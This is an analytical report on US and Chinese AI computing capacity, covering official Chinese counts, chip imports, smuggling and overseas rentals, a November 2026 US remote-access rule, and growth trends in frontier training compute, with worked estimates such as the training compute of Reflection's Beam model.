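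That is well above Epoch AI's 5 percent, but the official figure isn't necessarily inflated. A count of machines in Chinese data centres could include smuggled Nvidia chips, chips from Cambricon and other small makers, and machines from before 2022. Epoch AI's ownership estimate, plus just the low end of its range for smuggling and a modest amount for the smaller makers, comes to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the same as the official count.

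There are still reasons to be careful with the count, which rose by only 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025 and then by 802 in the second half of the year. The second increase equals about 810,000 H100s, more than all the chips Huawei made in 2025. Some of it may be chips that data centres had bought earlier, or the authorities may have started counting more sites. The increase of 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026 is easier to believe, given how many chips Huawei, Nvidia and the smaller makers shipped in China in those months.

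Installed capacity can also sit idle. Li's *China AI surge with 5,000 firms and 788 EFLOPS capacity* reports both the official total and a persistent mismatch between supply and demand. Rated speeds can exaggerate capacity too. Nvidia advertises a second speed, twice the first, for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers, so a data centre that reported this speed would appear twice as large.

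The Star's headline about "dark compute" comes from comparing the official count with China's entries in the Top500, which add up to about one six-thousandth as much. We can infer very little about hidden AI capacity from this gap, because the Top500 measures speed at 64-bit precision, which AI developers hardly use. Participation is also voluntary, and China stopped submitting systems in 2022.

The ministry's reported target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS. If that is also at 16 bits, it equals 9.9 million H100s, or about half the world's total at the end of 2025. China would need to grow its capacity by about 40 percent a year from June 2026 to reach it. Its official count almost tripled in the year to June 2026, so the target looks easy to beat unless chip supplies get much worse.

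### Why the share fell while the stock grew

Chinese AI computing capacity has grown every year for which there is an estimate. By IDC's count, it rose almost tenfold between 2020 and 2024, from 75 to 725 EFLOPS. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has declined.

The share fell because Chinese companies received a smaller fraction of new chips than they held of existing ones. By Voronoi's estimates, Huawei supplied only 3 percent of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025. If Chinese companies ended the year with 1.1 million H100-equivalents and bought almost no other chips that quarter, their stock grew by 14 percent while the world's grew by 29 percent, and their share fell from 6.3 to 5.5 percent.

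After the export controls began, Chinese companies could legally buy only weaker versions of Nvidia's best chips, and in 2025 tighter controls on the H20 interrupted even those sales. Huawei's growth replaced some of the lost supply but was far too small to keep up with American purchases.

Export controls explain only part of this, because the American hyperscalers have pulled ahead of other buyers too. Their share of the world's compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. This eight-point gain is larger than China's entire share, so much of it came from other owners.

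In Pilz and colleagues' data, China's share fell much more steeply, from about 40 percent at the start of 2022 to 15 percent in March 2025. The researchers are unsure whether the 2022 peak was real or resulted from which systems they happened to find. The second explanation seems more likely, since the share was only about 20 percent in 2019.

Whether the decline continued in 2026 is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world's stock would have reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by June 2026, and China's official count would be just under 7 percent of it, almost the same as a year earlier. That estimate depends on an unexplained jump in the official count in late 2025. The absolute gap kept widening, however. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's chip partner Broadcom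 shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s, nearly as much compute as China's entire official stock in June.

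## How much compute can Chinese developers use, counting imported, smuggled and rented chips?

American users will have 8.1 times as much AI compute as Chinese users at the end of 2026, according to *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), published with the Institute for Progress in December. Chinese users would have about 12 percent of the American amount. McGuire put Huawei's production at 2 to 4 percent of Nvidia's for 2026 and 2027. The Chinese share of compute is much higher than Huawei's share of production because Chinese developers also import, smuggle and rent American chips.

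Pilz and Khan give several ratios, and the choice between them matters.

| What they compare, end of 2026 | US to China | China as a percentage of the US |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in data centres in each country | 11 to 1 | 9% |
| Compute by the user's home country | 8.1 to 1 | 12% |
| Compute of the five largest developers on each side | 10 to 1 | 10% |
| Memory bandwidth of the same developers | 6.2 to 1 | 16% |

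Their report also estimates that Chinese companies rent about 670,000 B300-equivalents overseas, a third of the compute they can use. That implies they can use about 2 million B300-equivalents in total, of which 1.3 million are in China. By the ratios in the table, American users would have about 16 million, and data centres in the United States would hold about 15 million.

The US-to-China ratio is higher when analysts count chips by location than by user, mainly because chips that Chinese developers rent abroad count for China only when counted by user. The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, because Chinese developers rely on chips such as Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascends, which have more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed than Nvidia's best chips.

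These projections depend on private contracts and on smuggling, which nobody can observe directly. Pilz and Khan give an 80 percent interval of 6 to 18 for the ratio of American to Chinese compute among the largest developers, so the Chinese developers would have between 6 and 17 percent as much compute as the Americans. The report also has a policy aim, stated in its title, and the Institute for Progress has argued for tighter export controls before.

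Other recent estimates are close, though. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates a US advantage of 9 to 1. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of how US controls might change, Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and expects a ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 if the controls don't tighten much. By that measure, Pilz and Khan's figures imply about 7 to 1 for the end of 2026.

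### What single developers have

Pilz and Khan estimate that at the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents, Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, about 350,000, and DeepSeek about 35,000. OpenAI would have about five times as much computing power as Seed and about fifty times as much as DeepSeek.

Seed has unusually large amounts of compute for a Chinese developer. The five largest American developers together have 10 times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones, so if OpenAI has only 5 times as much as Seed, the other four American developers must together have more than 10 times as much as the other four Chinese ones.

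DeepSeek has so little compute that a single order could double it. It is reportedly buying 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would give it about 36,000 B300-equivalents, as much as Pilz and Khan expect it to have in total.

Pilz and Khan's unit is probably a B300 running at 8 bits, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At 4 bits, a B300 would be worth almost four H100s, and the American and Chinese totals would together come to about 70 million H100-equivalents. But the whole world would have only about 53 million at the end of 2026 if sales kept growing at the rate Epoch AI reports.

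At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 4.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* put OpenAI at 1.74 million in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic at 1.19 million. OpenAI's compute would have grown 2.3-fold in a year and Anthropic's 3.4-fold. Both increases are believable, although OpenAI's growth would have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

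### Legal imports

In 2025 the Institute for Progress warned that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20s for over $16 billion, which would more than double China's stock of the chip. The H20 is much slower than Nvidia's H100, so 1.3 million of them have only about as much computing power as 190,000 H100s.

Some of that order may never have arrived, and Epoch AI puts all of Nvidia's legal sales to China through 2025 at only about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

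The H200 is much more valuable to Chinese developers because it is as fast as the H100. TIME cites a CNAS estimate that the January 2026 rule allowing H200 exports could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of chips that CNAS expected Chinese manufacturers to make that year. By January, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered over two million H200s, whose combined compute the Institute for Progress compares to that of one lab the size of OpenAI.

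Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded in February that the H200 decision would help Chinese firms make up for their compute shortage in the short term. That depended on the chips arriving, but according to Rhodium Group, the Chinese government is trying to do without American chips to push its companies towards self-reliance, even though those companies want them.

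IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. This is the best public evidence on deliveries, but it doesn't separate the H200 from other models. Even if all the chips were H200s, Chinese buyers had received only a third of what they ordered. If most were H20s, the shipments added as little as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Evidence from the autumn also suggests that H200s were scarce. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 3 million of Nvidia's export-compliant RTX PRO 5500s, which they would have had less reason to do if they could get all the H200s they wanted. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that RTX PRO 5500s were running short too.

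### Smuggling

Estimates of smuggled compute have risen sharply, partly because smuggling seems to have grown. Epoch AI cites an early estimate by Grunewald and Fist of over 100,000 A100s and H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 is roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 percent of the world's compute.

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the electricity the chips need, so the number of chips depends on the model. A data centre needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 kilowatts for each B300, including the rest of the server and the cooling. So 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B300s, which is 1.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

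Most of the data behind that figure is private, but Nanos and colleagues also published an argument based on trade statistics. Taiwan, where manufacturers build many AI servers, records the country it ships each server to. China records the country where the server was made, even if it arrived through Malaysia. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China.

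That alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Price is stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server and about the price of one with eight of Nvidia's best chips. The average price also jumped in 2026.

Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips. If all of them were B300s, they would have the computing power of 500,000 H100s. Adding these to Epoch AI's figure of 600,000 for the end of 2025 gives 1.1 million, the low end of the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts.

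The agreement is encouraging but rough. Some of the $11 billion probably paid for ordinary servers, and some may have paid for H200 servers that the US government had licensed. But the figure leaves out chips that reached China from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Huang's statement makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but it is consistent with both small and large estimates of its scale.

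### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. Pilz and Khan estimate these rentals at 670,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

Nscale, a British cloud company, revealed one such arrangement in its plans to sell shares. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance rented these 2,000-plus chips from Nscale in Norway. The subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. For ByteDance, the deal was only about 0.3 percent of the overseas total.

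Larger deals must account for most of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Early in 2026 the researcher Erich Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, wrote that ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer and that their biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. If it did, this one site holds more than a third of the total that Pilz and Khan estimate. The cluster also helps explain how ByteDance's Seed could have ten times as much compute as DeepSeek.

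In August, before the November scandals, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Downing reports that in early November, before the US government acted, Nvidia required its cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. If this quota had applied to 2025 revenue, Nscale would have missed it by a wide margin.

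### Adding up the channels

The estimates for each channel come from different analysts, so we can add them up and compare the result with Pilz and Khan's total.

| Source of compute, late 2026 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips made through 2025 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Huawei chips made in 2026 | 0.9 |
| Chips from other Chinese makers | 0.5–0.8 |
| Nvidia chips sold legally through 2025 | 0.4 |
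| Nvidia chips sold legally in the first half of 2026 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 1.1–1.7 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.1–6.7 |

The Huawei rows use Epoch AI's estimates. The row for other Chinese makers is based on the assumption that their compute equals 33 to 50 percent of Huawei's. The smuggling row uses SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts, and the rental row is Pilz and Khan's own estimate.

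Pilz and Khan's total of 2 million B300-equivalents is about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, a little below the bottom of this range. The difference could come from chips that Chinese companies have bought but not yet installed. IDC may also have counted some smuggled chips as Nvidia shipments, in which case the table counts them twice. Or Pilz and Khan's figure may be too low. If the American total and the table are both right, the US advantage is between 5.5 and 7.3 to 1, instead of 8.1 to 1.

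Pilz and Khan's figures imply about 3 million H100-equivalents in China, while the table implies 3.6 to 5.2 million. China's official count supports the lower total. It was 2.2 million in June 2026 and would reach 2.8 million in December if it grew as much in the second half of the year as in the first. But the official count may miss many smuggled chips, because their owners have an obvious reason not to report them.

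The table also shows how the production ratio can be 2 to 4 percent when the access ratio is 12 percent. All the chips Huawei has made equal about 4 percent of the compute American users have. Adding other Chinese makers raises this to 5 or 6 percent, still only half of what Pilz and Khan think Chinese users have. Most of the rest comes from Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman similarly concluded that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still relied mainly on Nvidia chips in 2025.

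### How a forecast from early 2026 turned out

Grunewald also forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute in 2026, as a central estimate, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He left out rented chips because the renter doesn't own them. He expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60 percent of this compute and Huawei's Ascends about 25 percent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally outside China through intermediaries.

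His forecast for Huawei was probably too low. It implies that Ascend chips would supply the equivalent of about 80,000 B300s, while Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 390,000, based on 8-bit speed. Each Ascend counts for less if he was comparing 4-bit speeds, but even then Epoch AI's figure would be about 230,000. Like Patel and colleagues, he expected the memory shortage to limit how many chips Huawei could finish, and the Ascend 950PR seems to have partly avoided that shortage.

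The forecast for legal imports looks too high, though the evidence is weaker. It is equivalent to between 440,000 and 730,000 H200s, depending on the unit. Nvidia could have delivered that many over the whole year only if H200s made up a large part of its Chinese sales, and Chinese buyers' interest in the RTX PRO 5500 suggests they didn't.

Smuggling also seems to have been larger than he expected. His forecast leaves about 50,000 B300-equivalents for smuggled chips and illegally made Ascends combined, whereas SemiAnalysis's trade data suggest up to 220,000 smuggled chips in 2026.

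These errors only partly cancel out. On these estimates, Huawei, the smaller Chinese makers and smugglers would together have supplied 500,000 to 800,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, excluding any legal imports, which is near or above the top of Grunewald's interval. He was right that China would acquire far less compute than the United States, but he expected most of it to come from legal imports, which the US government could block by refusing licences. Much more of it seems to have come from Chinese designers and smugglers.

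### What the November 2026 rule could remove

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the one on remote access. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

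The rule requires a licence for new shipments to data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies. It also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts renting them to Chinese customers.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a TPP of 12 million, added up across all the chips that serve these customers. That equals only about 200 B300s or 760 H100s, and the 2,000 B200s that ByteDance rented in Norway come to at least 72 million. Cloud companies can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between linked sites, because the rule treats data centres that work together as a single data centre. To rent out 670,000 B300s without passing the threshold, they would need more than 3,000 separate data centres.

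The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives existing services a 90-day grace period, ending on 17 February 2027. Data centres that want to keep their Chinese customers must have a licence by then or "face future export restrictions". Pilz and Khan's projection for the end of 2026 falls within this period, so most of the effect should come later.

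If Chinese companies lost every chip they rent abroad, they would have about 1.3 million B300-equivalents left, and the American advantage would rise from 8.1 to 1 to about 12 to 1. If American companies then rented those chips, it would be almost 13 to 1. Rhodium Group also estimates 12 to 1, for 2027, but its scenario assumes much more, with the United States enforcing the remote-access rule, stopping smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences.

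The actual loss will probably be smaller. Officials will review licence applications case by case and could approve some rentals. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok, which could protect some of ByteDance's compute. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company uses a chip to recommend videos or to train a language model. Morrison Foerster says the government's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are also open to challenge.

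Another gap in export controls is that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The controls apply when chips leave the country, so they are poorly suited to restricting chips that stay there.

The licence requirement for exports to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries may curb smuggling more than rental. SemiAnalysis infers from trade data that AI servers have reached China through both Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department also put trade restrictions on seven Southeast Asian entities on 23 November. One was Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

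Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia quickly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that within ten days of the announcement, the price of renting a B300 was falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers. The falling prices suggest that Chinese customers had been renting a large part of the region's capacity.

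Some of those chips could still end up in China. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the announcement, and mentions a vendor in Shenzhen who also sells to Russians and Iranians. Even before the rule, Downing put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million, so a data centre with no tenants has a strong incentive to sell to smugglers. If a chip moved from a Malaysian data centre to a Chinese one, Chinese access would be unchanged, and the US government would have less control over the chip.

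The rule also does little about Chinese models that other companies run. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so any cloud company can download and serve them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counts at least 16 providers outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. The compute they use belongs to no Chinese company, so it isn't included in any of the access ratios. DeepSeek can't train a new model on this compute, but it lets DeepSeek's models reach far more users than the company's own 35,000 B300-equivalents could serve.

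## How fast is the compute needed to train leading models growing?

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since about 2018. China's official count of its installed compute grew more slowly, almost tripling in the year to June 2026. A Chinese developer whose compute grows only as fast as the national total therefore falls further behind the largest training runs each year. The four- to fivefold figure is an estimate, and it has become harder to check since early 2025 because the leading developers publish little about their newest models.

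### Two ways to estimate a training run

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For each token, the chips do one multiplication and one addition with every active weight (each weight the model uses for that token), which is 2 FLOP per weight. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes another 4 FLOP per weight. The total is 6 FLOP per active weight per token.

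The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and their utilisation.

Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to try both methods. The American company Reflection released Beam, an open model, in November 2026. It has 23.4 billion active weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its initial training took 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, each rated at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

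- **From the model:** 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **From the hardware:** 6,144 × 1.89 million × 2,250 trillion × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 0.18 is the average utilisation while the job was running. The 0.77 is the fraction of the 21.9 days that contributed to the finished model. Reflection had to restart the job 103 times, losing some progress each time, and used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days.

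The two results are within 10 percent of each other, but Reflection used the same 6-FLOP rule to calculate its utilisation, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the methods were independent. The rule omits some of the arithmetic, but Reflection estimates that the main omission is only about 2 percent of the total.

Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. Anyone who applied a figure in that range to Beam's chip count and training time would have overestimated its compute by a factor of two to four. Epoch AI prefers to count operations for this reason.

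Chip-hours can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took almost exactly as much compute as Beam. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, while Beam needed 3.2 million on much faster chips.

### The growth rate

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. McGuire uses a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018, and a 2024 Epoch AI study found the same rate, with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The 4.2 figure covers all kinds of AI models, not just language models.

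The doubling time in months is 12 times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. A growth factor of 4.2 gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.435, or 5.8 months.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 7.0 months | 390 times |
| 4 times | 6.0 months | 1,000 times |
| 4.2 times | 5.8 months | 1,300 times |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | 3,100 times |

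The rates look similar, but over five years fivefold growth produces a model three times as large as fourfold growth does.

The 3.3 in the table also comes from the 2024 study. Epoch AI got it by including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. They were so large for their time that they make later growth look slow. Leaving them out is sensible, since they have little in common with a language model, but two old data points can make a large difference to the estimate.

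### How good is the data?

Almost every published growth rate for training compute comes from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it advanced the state of the art, has over 1,000 citations or over a million monthly users, was historically significant, or cost more than $1 million to develop. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Some of its studies use the top five instead, which barely changes the growth rate.

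Each entry has a confidence label. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" entries, and about 31 for "speculative" entries.

Errors that large would make a comparison between two models unreliable, but they matter less for a trend in which compute has grown 10,000-fold. If Epoch AI had overestimated the compute of all the newest models by a factor of 3 and none of the old ones, the true growth rate would be about 4-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

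Missing figures are a bigger problem. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It had no estimate for eight of them and rated its estimates for only nine of the others "high-precision". None of those nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Epoch AI infers the training compute of many closed models by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. In tests, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also stopped working for the newest models, because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 do long calculations before they answer, which raises their scores without any increase in training compute.

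Estimates of training compute are uncertain, as those for GPT-4.5 show. The mid-2025 list puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put the cost of GPT-4.5's initial training at around $200 million. It put xAI's Grok 4 at about $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, $200 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the figure in the list.

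### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into its parts.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute | 4.17 times | 3.74–4.62 | |

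The three rates multiply to 3.6 rather than 4.17 because Epoch AI doesn't know all three quantities for every model. For the models where it does, the product of the three quantities grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. Utilisation may have contributed a further factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models in the data have a utilisation figure.

Epoch AI doesn't calculate a separate rate for lower-precision arithmetic, so the table has no row for it. Developers typically trained at 32 bits before 2019 and at 16 bits afterward. Epoch AI looks up each chip's speed in the format the developer used, so the speed gained by switching to 16 bits is probably part of the 1.41.

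Each such gain happens only once. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed, so if developers spread the move over three years, it would multiply compute by 1.26 a year for those three years. Beam still used mostly 16-bit numbers in 2026, so some developers have yet to make this gain. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a move to 8 bits would raise measured compute even if the lower precision made training slightly less effective.

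Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. A developer who starts a run today commits to today's methods, and often to today's chips, while a competitor who waits a few months can use better ones. If the first run is long enough, the later one overtakes it. Epoch AI calculates that this happens when runs last about nine months, and that runs for leading language models will reach that length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow by only 2.7 to 3.6 times a year unless developers added chips faster.

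Training for longer is the easiest way to make up for a small cluster, but it stops being worthwhile after nine months. That limit therefore matters more to a developer that can't get many chips.

### Has the trend held since 2025?

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
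| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest training run grew by a factor of 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, so the trend held until the middle of 2025.

It is unclear whether the trend continued after Grok 4, which Epoch AI's summary still lists as the largest known run. If nobody had trained anything larger by December 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would have fallen to 3.1 times a year. For growth to have stayed on trend, someone must have completed a run of 3.5 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, seven to ten times as large as Grok 4.

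The dashboard's figure of 5 times a year doesn't settle this. Epoch AI updated it in November 2026, but the data behind it seem to run only from 2020 to about 2025, because fivefold annual growth takes 5.7 years to reach the 10,000-fold increase that the dashboard reports. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest run in the same database up to August 2026 and describes the growth as still exponential. But the chart starts in 2010 and each step on its axis is a factor of ten, so a year without growth would hardly show.

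A run on that scale was physically possible. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the compute of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, it could do 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. At the 13 percent that Beam achieved, counting all interruptions, it could do 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Developers have the money too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although much of that pays for serving models and running experiments. At least one of these companies has probably trained a model larger than Grok 4 by now, but nobody outside them can say how much larger.

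The best models have not always been the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, the compute used for the largest models would have grown 56-fold in that time. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, though it probably used less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

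### Reinforcement learning

Epoch AI explains GPT-5 by saying that OpenAI focused on post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training on huge amounts of text. The growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute.

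Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of the compute used for initial training would match it after eight months. Further increases would then add noticeably to total training compute, so Epoch AI expected the total to start rising again and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

For example, Reflection trained its 2026 model Beam with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips. This took 2.2 times as many chip-days as the model's initial training. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at problems, and Reflection says the model's abilities were still improving at the end.

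Measured in FLOP, though, reinforcement learning was probably the smaller part. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per weight for each token the model generates and 6 for each token it trains on. Generating text therefore takes relatively little arithmetic, but it keeps many chips busy reading from memory. Between 80 and 84 percent of Reflection's chips generated attempts, and the remaining 1,600 to 2,100 adjusted the weights.

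Reflection doesn't give the utilisation of those remaining chips. In the stage just before reinforcement learning, utilisation was 7.7 to 13.7 percent. If it stayed in that range, and if Reflection trained on every token the model generated, reinforcement learning used between 0.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 27 to 64 percent as much compute as initial training. That would be 50,000 to 110,000 tokens per attempt, which is plausible for long programming tasks.

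So a count in FLOP understates the hardware that reinforcement learning needs. Epoch AI's database may miss some reinforcement learning altogether, since it records later training in a separate column when the developer describes that training as fine-tuning. The shift toward reinforcement learning also helps Chinese developers a little, because Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in compute.

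### Two meanings of "needed"

McGuire writes that the compute "needed" for a leading training run grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. That is true for a developer that wants to match the largest runs. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability is falling because developers keep finding better methods. Epoch AI estimates that it falls about threefold a year, with an interval of 2 to 6.

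At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023, would have needed about 8 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, a quarter of what Reflection used for Beam's initial training. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore keep improving its models, even as it falls further behind the compute used in the largest training runs.

### Training compute in the United States and China

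Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database by country and release year. The United States and China account for nearly all of that compute.

The split between the two is much less stable. The table below adds up the models from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that have a compute estimate, and counts Google's models as American.

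| Year of release | US (10²⁵ FLOP) | China (10²⁵ FLOP) | Other countries (10²⁵ FLOP) | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 23% |
| First half of 2025 | 81.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1% |

The swings in China's share of training compute on this list, from zero to 23 percent and then down to 1 percent, are too large to be real. Grok-3 alone makes up more than half of the 2025 total. The list leaves out models below 10²⁵ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which understates China's share. It also leaves out eight models that have no compute estimate, and because all eight came from OpenAI or Google, this overstates China's share. Poleg's chart includes smaller models, but it can't include those without an estimate either.

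The 23 percent for 2024 is probably too high for another reason. One model, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, accounts for half of the Chinese total that year, and Epoch AI inferred its compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on three Chinese models with known compute, the method overestimated the compute of all three, by factors of 1.1 to 4.6. If GLM-4-Plus used half the estimated compute, China's share for 2024 would be 18 percent.

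Comparing the largest single runs avoids some of these problems. In mid-2025, the largest Chinese model with a high-precision estimate of training compute was ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-3 used 18 times as much.

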